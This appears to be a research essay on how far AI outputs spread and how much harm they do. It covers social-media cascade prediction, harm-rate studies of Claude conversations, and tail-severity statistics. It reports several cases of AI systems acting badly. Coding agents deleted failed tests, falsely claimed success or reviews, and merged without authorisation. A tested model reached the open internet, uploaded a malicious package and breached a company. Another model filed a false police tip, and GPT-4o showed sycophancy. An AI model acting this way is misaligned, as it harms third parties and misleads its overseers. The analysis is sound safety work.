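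More data might improve these results, but probably not without limit. Martin and colleagues simulated 8 billion cascades on a network resembling Twitter, where they could give the predictor perfect information about the starting account and how contagious each post was. When all posts were equally contagious, R² was about 0.93. When contagiousness varied by 15% around a low average, R² fell to 0.60. The predictor still had the exact value for every post, so the remaining variation was due to chance. Small errors in the predictor's information also lowered accuracy substantially. In one version of the simulation, increasing the error in estimated contagiousness from 20% to 30% lowered R² from 0.8 to below 0.6.

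R² is a harsh measure of how well a model predicts cascade size. If α is about 1.4, the variance of cascade size is theoretically infinite, so in any sample the variance depends mostly on a few giant cascades. A model could rank most tweets sensibly and still get a low R² because it mispredicted the size of those few. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is sensitive to outliers.

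Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, made their predictions after a cascade had begun. They studied 150,572 Facebook photos that people had reshared at least five times, and used the first five reshares to predict whether a photo would reach ten. This is a fair test because about half of all cascades double. In a Pareto distribution, half of the cascades that reach size k go on to reach 2^(1/α) times k. For these photos α was about 1.1, so half would reach about 1.9k.

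The model was right 79.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 78% of the time when it used only the speed of the first reshares and views, but only 55.8% of the time when it used only features of the photo and its caption. Predicting whether a cascade would double became easier as the cascade grew, so doubling from 25 reshares to 50 was easier to predict than doubling from 5 to 10. Predictions were right more than 80% of the time for photos from the pages of companies, brands and celebrities, but slightly less than 70% of the time for photos from individual users.

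*When GenAI Meets Fake News* (Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil, 2025) reports the most impressive figures, from a study of 5,660 Reddit posts in five communities, grouped into 1,804 cascades. Its AUC was 0.83 for identifying viral posts and 0.998 for identifying viral cascades. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen viral case higher than a randomly chosen non-viral one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

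| Study | What the model knew | What it predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and colleagues | The content and its past success | Number of retweets | R² below 0.05 |
| Martin and colleagues | Also the poster's followers and past success | Number of retweets | R² of 0.42 to 0.48 |
| Cheng and colleagues | The photo and caption | Whether 5 reshares become 10 | 56% correct |
| Cheng and colleagues | Also the poster and the first five reshares | Whether 5 reshares become 10 | 80% correct |
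| Chauhan and colleagues | The image and text of one post | Whether the post is in the top 20% | AUC of 0.83 |
| Chauhan and colleagues | Averages and counts over a whole cascade | Whether structural virality is high | AUC of 0.998 |

The model behind the 0.998 figure used information from the finished cascade, so it was not forecasting in the ordinary sense. Chauhan and colleagues averaged the features of all the posts in a cascade, including the last ones. The strongest predictors were the numbers of posts that their classifiers had flagged as AI-generated or as misinformation. A cascade with 20 flagged posts must have at least 20 posts, so these counts partly reveal its length. Length affects structural virality, especially because the study linked any post without a recorded source to the post just before it in time, which turns a long cascade into a long chain.

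The result for single posts is closer to a real forecast, because the model used only the image and the text. It is also the one result that seems to conflict with the finding that content hardly matters. But the task was easier, because the model only had to predict whether a post would be in the top fifth, not how far it would spread. Chauhan and colleagues achieved 87% accuracy, while labelling every post as not viral would have achieved 80%. The five communities also ranged from political discussion to historical propaganda posters. The model may partly have learned to recognise which community an image came from, which could help because some communities are more active than others.

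An evaluator testing a model before release has a prompt and an output, but normally doesn't know who will post the output or how quickly others will share it, so the content-only rows of the table are the closest match. Even a much better predictor would mostly flag posts that don't spread widely, because large cascades are so rare. Suppose it flagged 80% of the posts that will reach 100 reposts and only 20% of the others. About 250 posts in a million reach 100 reposts. The predictor would flag 200 of them along with almost 200,000 others, so only about one flagged post in a thousand would spread that widely. That is four times the rate among all posts, which helps somewhat in choosing what to test, but it is far too low to identify the outputs that will spread widely.

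After release, a developer could watch public posts and review those spreading quickly. The Facebook results suggest that the developer could predict fairly well whether a post's reshares will double once more. But a photo with five reshares has to double that number eleven times to pass 10,000, and if half of the cascades double at each stage, only about one in two thousand will get there. By the time a developer can reliably predict that a post will become very popular, many people will have already seen it.

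The average reach of a group of posts is easier to predict than the reach of a single post. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier Twitter study whose model explained only about a third of the variance in size between individual cascades but predicted average sizes almost perfectly. An evaluator may therefore be able to predict that outputs written for an account with ten million followers will reach far more people than outputs in private chats, and use this to assign stakes before testing. The evaluator mostly can't predict which of the account's posts will spread furthest. Cheng and colleagues found that even the same photo produced cascades of very different sizes when different people shared it separately.

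### Reach and harm

A post that reaches many people may do little harm. Drolsbach and colleagues used a language model to rate how believable each misleading post was and how much damage it could do if people acted on it. The AI-generated posts had more reach, but the model gave 77% of them the lowest rating for believability, compared with 62% of the others. It also rated 38% of them as low in potential harm, compared with 28% of the others. The AI-generated posts were more often about entertainment and less often about health or politics.

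Across all the misleading posts, those with medium or high potential for harm got fewer impressions but more reposts than low-harm posts, after adjusting for other differences. Weighting posts by impressions would therefore give the potentially more harmful ones less weight, while weighting by reposts would give them more. The harm ratings describe what could happen if people believed a post, and nobody measured whether they did.

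Counts of impressions and reposts also leave out much of an output's reach. A screenshot of a chatbot's answer starts a new cascade with no link to the original, so a study that traces links would miss the connection. Goel and colleagues point out that content also travels by email and through offline media. Chrysidis and colleagues found that Community Notes often link to Grok's replies or to shared chatbot conversations as evidence that a post is misleading. A Grok reply with 44 impressions could help determine what a note says under a post that millions of people see.

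Nobody knows whether including the reach that public counts miss would make the distribution more or less unequal. If people mostly forward answers to one or two friends, including it would add a little to many outputs and reduce the share held by the most popular ones. If it comes mostly from screenshots that spread widely, the public counts understate how concentrated reach is.

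## How often does a single output shape a consequential decision or action?

Outputs that hardly spread can still matter if someone acts on them, but counting how often this happens is hard. Chat logs rarely show the consequences, since most people don't come back to tell a chatbot how things turned out. News reports and court records do describe consequences, but they leave out the outputs that led to nothing.

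### Conversations with the potential for harm

*Who's in Charge?* examines logs of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for three ways a conversation could leave someone worse off. The user might come to believe something false, hand over moral judgements to the model (such as whether their partner is a bad person), or hand over decisions and actions that should reflect their own values (such as what to write to that partner).

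To protect users' privacy, AI models did the reading. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of three scales. For beliefs, "severe" means that the model confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information. On the other two scales it means that the user systematically left moral judgements to the model, or left it many decisions in several areas of life. Anthropic, where the study's lead researcher worked, published approximate rates for each level:

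| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The ratings measure potential harm, not actual harm. If someone with vague symptoms decides they have a rare disease and Claude agrees without any caveat, the conversation is rated severe even if a doctor corrects the mistake the next morning.

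The study also searched the transcripts for signs that the conversations had affected what users believed or did. In 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720 of the 1.5 million), the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. In 0.018% (roughly 270), the user appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Some of these people ended relationships or lost money. The paper describes the figures as probable lower bounds, because someone who regrets an action may never mention it to the chatbot.

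The large sample makes the severe rates look more certain than they are. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. Moderate potential for distorted actions is about 50 times as common as severe potential, so if Opus rated just 2% of the moderate cases too high, those errors would account for the entire severe rate of 1 in 6,000. Opus may also have rated some severe cases too low, and the first screening step missed a little over 10% of the relevant conversations.

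Rates also differed a lot by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one scale. The figure was roughly 5% for health and wellness and below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

This doesn't show that coding is safe, because the three scales don't cover faulty code. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions and found that the agent severely misrepresented its success in around 2%. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the tests. Like the ratings of Claude's conversations, the 2% measures behaviour that could cause harm.

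Often no single output is responsible. The severe cases that *Who's in Charge?* summarises typically ran to dozens of exchanges, and sometimes hundreds. In cases involving beliefs, most groups of similar conversations escalated: the user proposed a theory, Claude endorsed it, and the user returned with a bigger one. A grader who read only one of these replies might find it just slightly too agreeable.

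### Four cases, from output to consequence

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was being tested on making up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form saying that it might have information about one of them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

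Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of case as having minimal real-world impact. That seems right, but only because someone or something had marked the tip as spam. The stakes were still high, because the same words could have taken up days of detectives' time or given a grieving family false hope.

In 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury, filed a brief citing rulings that ChatGPT had made up. Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find the rulings. Instead of withdrawing the brief, Mata's lawyers responded to the judge's request for copies by submitting text that ChatGPT had also invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them $5,000 and wrote that things would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem earlier.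 He dismissed Mata's claim on the same day because Mata had sued too late, so the citations probably didn't change who won.

In a Georgia divorce case, the husband's lawyer drafted an order that relied on two rulings that didn't exist, and the trial judge signed it. After the wife appealed, the state's Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500 (*Shahid v. Esaam*, 2025). The judges suspected that an AI model had written the filings but did not establish it.

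The third case occurred during a cybersecurity evaluation of Claude Mythos 5. The model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* explains. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers download code. Fifteen third parties installed the package, and the model used it to get into a real security company's systems, according to SecurityWeek. Uploading it to a public library increased the harm because the package reached people who had nothing to do with the test.

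The false instructions don't fully excuse the model, because it still attacked the systems when researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that they were real. But Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

The last case is beneficial. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs, an automatic test scores them, and the models revise the best ones. One of these programs is a short rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind reported that the rule recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The benefit is large because the same few lines of code run continuously across all the data centres.

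Bad candidates did almost no harm, because the test discarded them before anyone used them. Similarly, a computer proof checker can reject any number of failed AI-written proofs of an open mathematical problem, and one correct proof is enough. Where such a check exists, the average quality of the outputs matters much less than the quality of the best one. A chatbot user who asks for medical advice usually gets one answer and has no such check for it.

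### Why incident collections can't give rates

One could try to collect many such cases and count them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers reports of AI incidents. A typical entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has an AI-generated summary of what happened and an explanation of why it qualifies as an incident.

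Incident collections can't show how often AI outputs fail, because they include only some of the failures and usually don't count the outputs that could have failed. By November 2025, for instance, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court cases involving material invented by AI. Without knowing how many filings lawyers had prepared with AI, nobody could estimate even roughly what share of them contained such material.

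The missing failures distort comparisons between kinds of failure, because some kinds are much easier to discover than others. Opposing lawyers look up citations, but few people investigate why a stranger stopped taking a medicine. Suppose there are 1,000 filings with invented rulings, of which half are discovered, and 50,000 harmful health decisions, of which 1% are discovered. Each kind of failure would contribute 500 entries to the collection, although the second is 50 times as common. The Philadelphia tip would probably never have entered any collection if Anthropic hadn't looked for it.

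Severe errors are also more likely to be discovered. An error that wastes an hour of someone's time doesn't make the news, so a collection overrepresents severe cases and makes harm look more concentrated than it is. Growth in the number of entries could come from worse models, more users or more journalists covering the subject. A collection can still show that something is possible and how it happened.

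Searching a complete set of records is better. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents in which it reached the open internet from a test, Fortune (2026) reported in July. The rate was about 1 in 47,000, but it applies only to runs of that kind. A later, wider search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four. Dividing four by 481 million would be a mistake, because all four incidents came from evaluations. One outside partner had built those evaluations, so even the 1 in 47,000 rate averages over a small group of runs with a much higher risk and a large group in which nothing happened.

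### One flaw in many conversations

Failures that share a cause tend to occur together, and statisticians call them correlated. A well-known example is an update to ChatGPT in April 2025.

OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April. Over the next few days, users noticed that the model had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them too readily. It praised poor ideas, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it had also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time.

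OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new model did well on standard tests, and users in small trials seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and the company released the model.

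User ratings of Claude's conversations suggest that a thumbs-up is a poor guide here. *Who's in Charge?* found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Ratings fell below the usual level only when there were signs that users had acted on a distorted value judgement or against their own values. Users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly.

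However, training on human preferences doesn't always make this worse. The researchers also used a preference model, which predicts the replies that people would favour, to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 test prompts. The share of replies with the problem hardly changed.

Correlation between failures can greatly change how harm is spread over time without changing the average. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and one in a thousand goes wrong. If the failures are independent, there will be about 100,000 a day, with a standard deviation of about 316. Suppose instead that nothing goes wrong on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day a faulty update makes one conversation in ten fail. The long-run failure rate is still one in a thousand, but 10 million failures come in a single day, and the standard deviation of the daily number is about 3,000 times larger.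 A tester who sampled conversations on any of the other 99 days would find no failures.

Individual failures can also be too slight to recognise. Suppose an update makes replies a little more flattering, so that graders comparing a new reply with an old one call the new one more flattering 52% of the time instead of 50%. It takes about 2,500 comparisons for that difference to reach two standard errors. A developer can easily run that many if it thinks to ask graders about flattery, but OpenAI's release tests didn't include the question.

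If most of the harm from chatbots comes this way, evaluators need to look for small shifts across many ordinary conversations as well as the worst individual outputs.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Developers can safely wait until after release to find a flaw only if the damage is reversible. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a setting low-stakes if no small set of decisions can do irrecoverable damage. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), he argues that developers in such a setting can keep training a model on new examples as it works and correct it before its mistakes add up to much, so its average behaviour over time is what matters. In a high-stakes setting, a few bad decisions could cause a disaster before developers could retrain the model.

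For a flaw in a low-stakes setting, the total harm is roughly the number of failures per day, times the harm from each, times the number of days until someone fixes it. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update after about three days. If the update had stayed in place for 81 days, the time Anthropic took to tell the police in Philadelphia about the false tip, the formula would give about 27 times the harm. Fast detection can therefore do as much good as a large reduction in the failure rate.

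The formula assumes that each failure does modest harm, and the two kinds of setting are not always easy to tell apart. Three days of flattery was a mistake OpenAI could reverse, but it might not have been reversible for a user who gave up a necessary medicine on the model's encouragement. Christiano's definition depends on whether a small number of decisions can do irrecoverable damage, so the classification of a setting depends on whether we consider damage to one person or to society.

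People can also change the stakes of an agent's actions without changing the model. Deleting a company's files is a high-stakes decision if there is no backup, but a fairly low-stakes one if there is. Holding an email in the outbox for ten minutes also lowers the stakes, as does using a bank that can reverse a payment. An evaluator who assigns stakes to an agent's actions therefore needs to know about the system around it. For actions that nobody can reverse, even a very low failure probability may be too high.

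### Do institutions catch the serious errors?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a strong case that few outputs will have large consequences because institutions will prevent it. They expect AI to spread slowly in highly consequential tasks, as electricity did in factories, because organisations need time to change how they work and because mistakes in these tasks can do serious harm. If they are right, the tail of the impact distribution is thinner than the models' abilities would suggest.

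Their evidence includes a list of about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most still rely on simple methods that are decades old. People who had adopted generative AI often used it little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then. Regulators also impose limits, and sometimes add new ones after an accident. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, they introduced new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers.

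Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to explain why caution is justified and adoption slow. The tool, sold by the American company Epic, looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its training inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to detect that doctors already suspected an infection. The example also suggests that adoption isn't always cautious, because hospitals were using the tool on patients before the problem came to light.

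The court cases support the objection fairly well. Avianca's lawyers had a strong incentive to check the other side's citations, and when a judge in Georgia missed the invented rulings, an appeal court found them. Successive checks can be very effective if they fail independently. Two such checks that each miss 10% of errors together miss only 1%. But if both miss the same errors, 10% still get through. The West Midlands Police advice went from the force to a safety advisory group, and neither caught the invented football match.

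That case also shows how AI can influence a decision even where official adoption is slow. Someone at the force could use a general-purpose chatbot and put its answer in a document without anyone approving an AI system for deciding who could attend football matches. Official adoption can also move ahead without enough checking, as with the Home Office's asylum tools, whose summaries experts rarely checked.

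Agents weaken the objection further, because an institution may have to deal with them even if it hasn't adopted any. Claude Haiku 4.5 found the Philadelphia police's website and filled in a form meant for the public, although the police hadn't chosen to use the model. The 15 parties that installed the malicious package hadn't agreed to take part in a test either.

An agent can also bypass a check or falsely report that one took place. Zhang found coding agents that added their changes to the main version of a project without authorisation, and others that falsely claimed a second AI agent had reviewed and approved their work. A developer who wants a second check therefore has to confirm from the reviewer's own records that the review took place.

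Checks work best where somebody gains from finding the error and has time to look for it, as in a lawsuit. A public tip line has neither advantage. If agents sent it thousands of plausible tips a day, its staff could read only a fraction, and a stricter spam filter would discard some genuine ones.

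## Do models' errors differ in severity as well as in number?

The harm an error does depends partly on how severe it is and partly on who acts on it. *ERRORQUAKE* concludes that models with similar error rates often differ in how severe their errors are. Zhou (2026) tested a related claim in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* and found that the apparent differences disappeared on closer inspection.

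### Severity and the slope b

*ERRORQUAKE* tested 21 open-weight models on 10,000 factual questions. Many of the questions were deliberately hard, and the models got between 50% and 66% of them wrong. Other language models graded each answer from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A correct answer scores 0, a wrong middle name 1, and the wrong year for a major event 2. An answer whose central claim is false scores 3, and one that is largely invented, such as a description of a law that doesn't exist, scores 4.

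The paper then describes each model's errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes, the Gutenberg–Richter law:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b·m

N(m) is the number of errors with severity m or higher, a sets the overall number, and b is the slope. Each extra point of severity divides N(m) by 10^b, which is 10 when b is 1 and about 3 when b is 0.5. A smaller b therefore means severe errors make up a larger share of the total.

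Estimating b requires a cutoff, because the law may hold only for the more severe errors. The estimate is 0.434 divided by (average severity − cutoff + 0.25), where the average includes only errors at or above the cutoff and 0.25 is half a step on the severity scale. *ERRORQUAKE* chose the cutoff for each model at which the law fitted best.

The main result is that 85 of the 210 pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but 95% confidence intervals for the slope, b, that didn't overlap. Only about 120 pairs had error rates that close, so this would be most of the comparable pairs. In the paper's clearest example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of questions wrong, but DeepSeek had a slope of 0.655 and Ministral 1.122. At these slopes, the number of errors falls by a factor of 4.5 for DeepSeek and 13 for Ministral with each extra point of severity.

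### The choice of cutoff

This example doesn't hold up, because the two slopes describe different parts of the scale. In the full results, DeepSeek's cutoff is 0.5, so its slope reflects all 5,548 of its errors. Ministral's cutoff is 2.5, and its slope reflects only its 231 most severe errors. The paper also gives the number of errors at each level for a subset of about 4,000 questions, which is enough to calculate both slopes from the same cutoff:

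| Cutoff | DeepSeek errors per million answers | Ministral errors per million answers | DeepSeek b | Ministral b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150,125 | 208,218 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 69,424 | 99,975 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | 11,028 | 18,291 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| 3.0 | 4,261 | 4,260 | 1.41 | 1.28 |

With a cutoff of 1.5 or 2.0, the two models' slopes are almost identical. At 2.5 they differ by 0.19, which is only about one standard error because the slopes are estimated from just 44 DeepSeek errors and 73 Ministral errors. At 3.0 each model has only 17 errors, and Ministral has the smaller slope. DeepSeek made fewer errors than Ministral at the first three cutoffs and the same number at the fourth, although it is supposed to have the worse tail.

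The problem affects many other pairs. *ERRORQUAKE* found 31 pairs with similar error rates but separate intervals when it used only automated grades. Of these, 19 include DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemma-2-27B, the only two models with a cutoff of 0.5 in the full results. With one cutoff for all models, the intervals were still separate for 22 pairs at 1.5, 38 at 2.0 and 27 at 2.5, but for only 2 at 3.0. Some models probably differ in how quickly their moderate errors become rarer as severity increases, but there is little evidence of this for the most severe errors.

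Seismologists have had similar trouble estimating b. In *How to be fooled searching for significant variations of the b-value*, Marzocchi, Spassiani and colleagues (2019) simulated earthquakes with a true slope of 1. In the sequences before large earthquakes, a standard test found a slope significantly below 1 in 23% of cases, instead of the expected 5%. They recommend at least a thousand events. Only DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma-2-27B had that many errors above their cutoffs. They also found that wide steps between levels make the estimate of b too low, while a cutoff within two points of the top of the scale makes it too high. The steps in *ERRORQUAKE* are half a point wide, and most of its cutoffs are 1 or 1.5 points below the maximum of 4.

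### Grades and robustness checks

The source of the figure of 85 pairs is also unclear. *ERRORQUAKE* attributes it to "human-consensus" scoring, but its main human study covered only 519 answers from 15 models. Fifteen models form only 105 pairs, and about 35 answers per model are too few to estimate a slope precisely. The paper also mentions human-consensus scores for 186,521 answers but doesn't explain how people produced them. It gives the number of questions as 10,000, but it describes eight subjects with five levels of difficulty and 100 questions at each level, which makes 4,000.

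The automated graders often disagreed with each other. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between two of them was 0.37, compared with 0.66 between two human raters. The automated graders were also too harsh. An expert reviewed 340 answers that had received a grade of 2 and considered 34% of them correct or nearly correct. This share ranged from 15% to 55% depending on the model, so harsh grading could make one model look worse than another. Still, the 15 models ranked in much the same order whether their slopes were based on human or automated grades, with a correlation of 0.89.

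*ERRORQUAKE* set criteria for its robustness checks in advance and reports that several checks failed. One tested whether the ranking of models by b would hold on a slightly coarser severity scale, and required a correlation of at least 0.85 with the original ranking. Merging the nine severity levels into seven gave a correlation of 0.43, and merging them into five gave 0.16. The ranking therefore depends on half-point distinctions, although a pilot study found that people could reliably tell apart only six of the nine levels. Correcting for harsh grading gave 0.847, just below the same threshold. The slopes did pass a check that repeated the analysis on random halves of the data.

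The paper's claim that larger models have heavier tails also depends on the cutoff. Among 14 dense models, the correlation between size and b was −0.56 with individually chosen cutoffs but +0.84 when every model had a cutoff of 1.5. The paper's explanation for the heavier tails is that larger models make fewer small slips and that fabrications make up a larger share of their remaining serious errors. A simpler explanation is that the cutoffs differed between large and small models. Gemma-2-27B and Seed-OSS-36B, two of the three largest of these models, had a cutoff of 0.5 on the subset of about 4,000 questions, and all 14 models have a smaller b when it is measured from 0.5 than from 1.5.

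If b were a stable property of a model, testers could use common, mild errors to predict rare, severe ones. *ERRORQUAKE* tested this by fitting b to errors on easy questions and predicting how many errors of severity 3 or higher each model would make on hard ones. The predicted and actual counts had a rank correlation of 0.44, well below the required 0.75. Only 4 of the 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual count, and the other 17 were too low. On average, b was similar for easy and hard questions, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity, an increase that could not be predicted from the easy questions alone.

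Mild and severe errors may also have different causes. Human raters classified 71% of the mildest errors as failures to recall a fact and none as fabrications, while 39% of errors graded 2 or higher were fabrications. However, only fabrications can receive the scale's two highest grades, so some of this difference comes from how the grades are defined.

### The generalised Pareto distribution

Zhou studied the tail index ξ, which comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. The method is to choose a high threshold and look only at how far scores exceed it. According to a theorem stated in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025), these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution under mild conditions, whatever the distribution looks like below the threshold. The chance that a score above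 the threshold exceeds it by more than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the typical size of the excess and ξ sets how slowly larger excesses become rare. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ).

Suppose σ is 1. If ξ is 0.5, about one in 36 of the scores above the threshold exceeds it by more than 10. If ξ is 0, only about one in 22,000 does. If ξ is −0.2, none do, because a negative ξ implies a maximum score, here 5 above the threshold.

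The slope b determines the scale σ, not the tail index ξ. A straight line in the Gutenberg–Richter formula corresponds to an exponential distribution, for which ξ is always 0 and σ equals 0.434/b. Two models can therefore have different slopes and the same tail index.

### Five gates for a claim about tail shape

Zhou tested whether two models could have the same average toxicity and the same CVaR (the average toxicity of the worst tenth of their outputs) but different tail indices. Zhou had four open-weight models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, continue 30,000 text openings. The classifier Detoxify then estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic.

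Before the main runs, Zhou fixed five conditions, called gates, that any pair of models had to meet:

1. Their average scores are nearly equal.
2. The averages of their worst tenths are nearly equal.
3. Each model has enough scores above the threshold, by default at least 500.
4. The generalised Pareto distribution fits those scores.
5. The estimate of ξ hardly changes when the threshold moves slightly.

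For a pair that passes, a difference in ξ counts only if it exceeds 0.10 and the two confidence intervals don't overlap.

Estimates of ξ can be unreliable when they are based on too few extreme scores. Zhou compared one model with a copy of itself that had random noise added to its inputs. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, the top 5% of scores gave a ξ of 0.69 for the original and 0.97 for the noisy copy, a difference of 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009. The generalised Pareto distribution had fitted the pilot data well, so checking the fit would not have revealed the problem.

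The pilot found a difference in ξ of 0.28 between the two versions, which is barely more than one standard error. The standard error of an estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of scores above the threshold. The pilot had 100 such scores per version, so with ξ around 0.8 the standard error was about 0.18 for each estimate and 0.25 for their difference.

The same formula gives the number of extreme scores each model needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level:

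n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(1 + ξ)²/Δ²

When ξ is near 0 and Δ is 0.10, n is about 1,570 extreme scores per model. If extreme scores are the top 5%, each model must produce about 31,400 responses. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes four times as many. Heavier tails also require more data. When ξ is 0.9, detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 5,700 extreme scores per model. These numbers are minimums. In simulations with about 1,500 extreme scores, Zhou's stricter rule detected a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time, and its detection rate reached 80% only for differences of about 0.15.

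The scoring scale produced the large values of ξ. When estimated from the top 5% of scores, ξ was between 0.91 and 1.21 for the four models, which would normally indicate very heavy tails. But the scores are probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so their distribution can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense. Many toxic responses had scores just below 1, and the generalised Pareto distribution fitted badly for three of the four models. For Mistral-Nemo, ξ was 1.21 when estimated from the top 5% of scores and −1.01 when estimated from the top 1%.

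Zhou then converted each probability s to log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. This spreads out the probabilities crowded near 1, so 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. On the new scale, the distribution fitted the top 1% of values for all four models, and their tail indices were between −0.18 and 0, so the apparent heavy tails disappeared.

One more false positive appeared after this correction. At the top 3% of scores, the ξ estimates for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139, their confidence intervals didn't overlap, and the pair passed the first four gates. It failed the fifth because Qwen's ξ changed too much when the threshold moved. A researcher reporting only the 3% threshold could have published the difference as a real finding.

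In the final comparison, only one of the six pairs was similar enough in both averages to test the original question. The two models' tail indices differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10, and their confidence intervals overlapped. This is weak evidence that the models have the same tail shape. The protocol has also confirmed differences only in simulations, never on real data, so it might be too strict.

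*ERRORQUAKE*'s slopes would probably fail a similar stability test. Ministral's slope, for instance, rises from 0.80 to 1.28 as the cutoff moves from 1.5 to 3.0.

### Counting severe errors

Establishing how many severe errors a model makes takes far less data than establishing the shape of its tail. Suppose two models each give 10,000 answers, and one makes 100 severe errors while the other makes 50. The difference of 50 is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With the same 150 errors, a tester could reliably detect a difference in tail index only if it were about 0.5 or more, even with ξ near 0.

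*ERRORQUAKE*'s data show the same contrast. With a cutoff of 3.0 for all models, comparing slopes separated 2 pairs of models with similar error rates, while counting the errors at or above 3.0 separated 58 such pairs.

The size of these differences is less certain. The paper's claim that models with matched accuracy differ about tenfold in catastrophic errors mixes two sets of questions. On the full set, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-4-Maverick had nearly equal error rates, 55.8% and 55.4%. The counts of severe errors come from the smaller set, where Gemma made about 21 times as many severe errors as Llama but had a much lower overall error rate, 38.7% compared with 55.3%. Among pairs with similar error rates on the smaller set, the largest ratio between their severe error counts is about 3.5.

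Gemma's result could mean that the model errs less often but much more severely. The result could also come from the grading, because the second grader failed on many of the smaller models' answers. Only 95 of Phi-3.5-mini's 4,000 answers received two grades.

Grading can be more reliable when experts decide in advance how bad each error would be. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) adapted 100 cases from questions that doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions, and an error counted as severe only if all three agreed. The automated grader then only had to identify which of these actions a model had recommended. Its agreement with physicians was 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about the same as the physicians' agreement with one another. On the same measure, *ERRORQUAKE*'s graders scored 0.29. Wu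 and colleagues found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the AI system.

### Severity scores and consequences

A slope like b is more informative for earthquakes because each whole point of magnitude represents about 32 times as much energy. *ERRORQUAKE*'s scale has no fixed relation to harm, so the same grades could correspond to very different distributions of harm. If each point multiplied harm by ten, an exponential distribution of grades would be a Pareto distribution of harm with α equal to b, and a few errors could dominate the total. If each point added the same amount of harm, no error could be more than eight times as bad as the mildest one.

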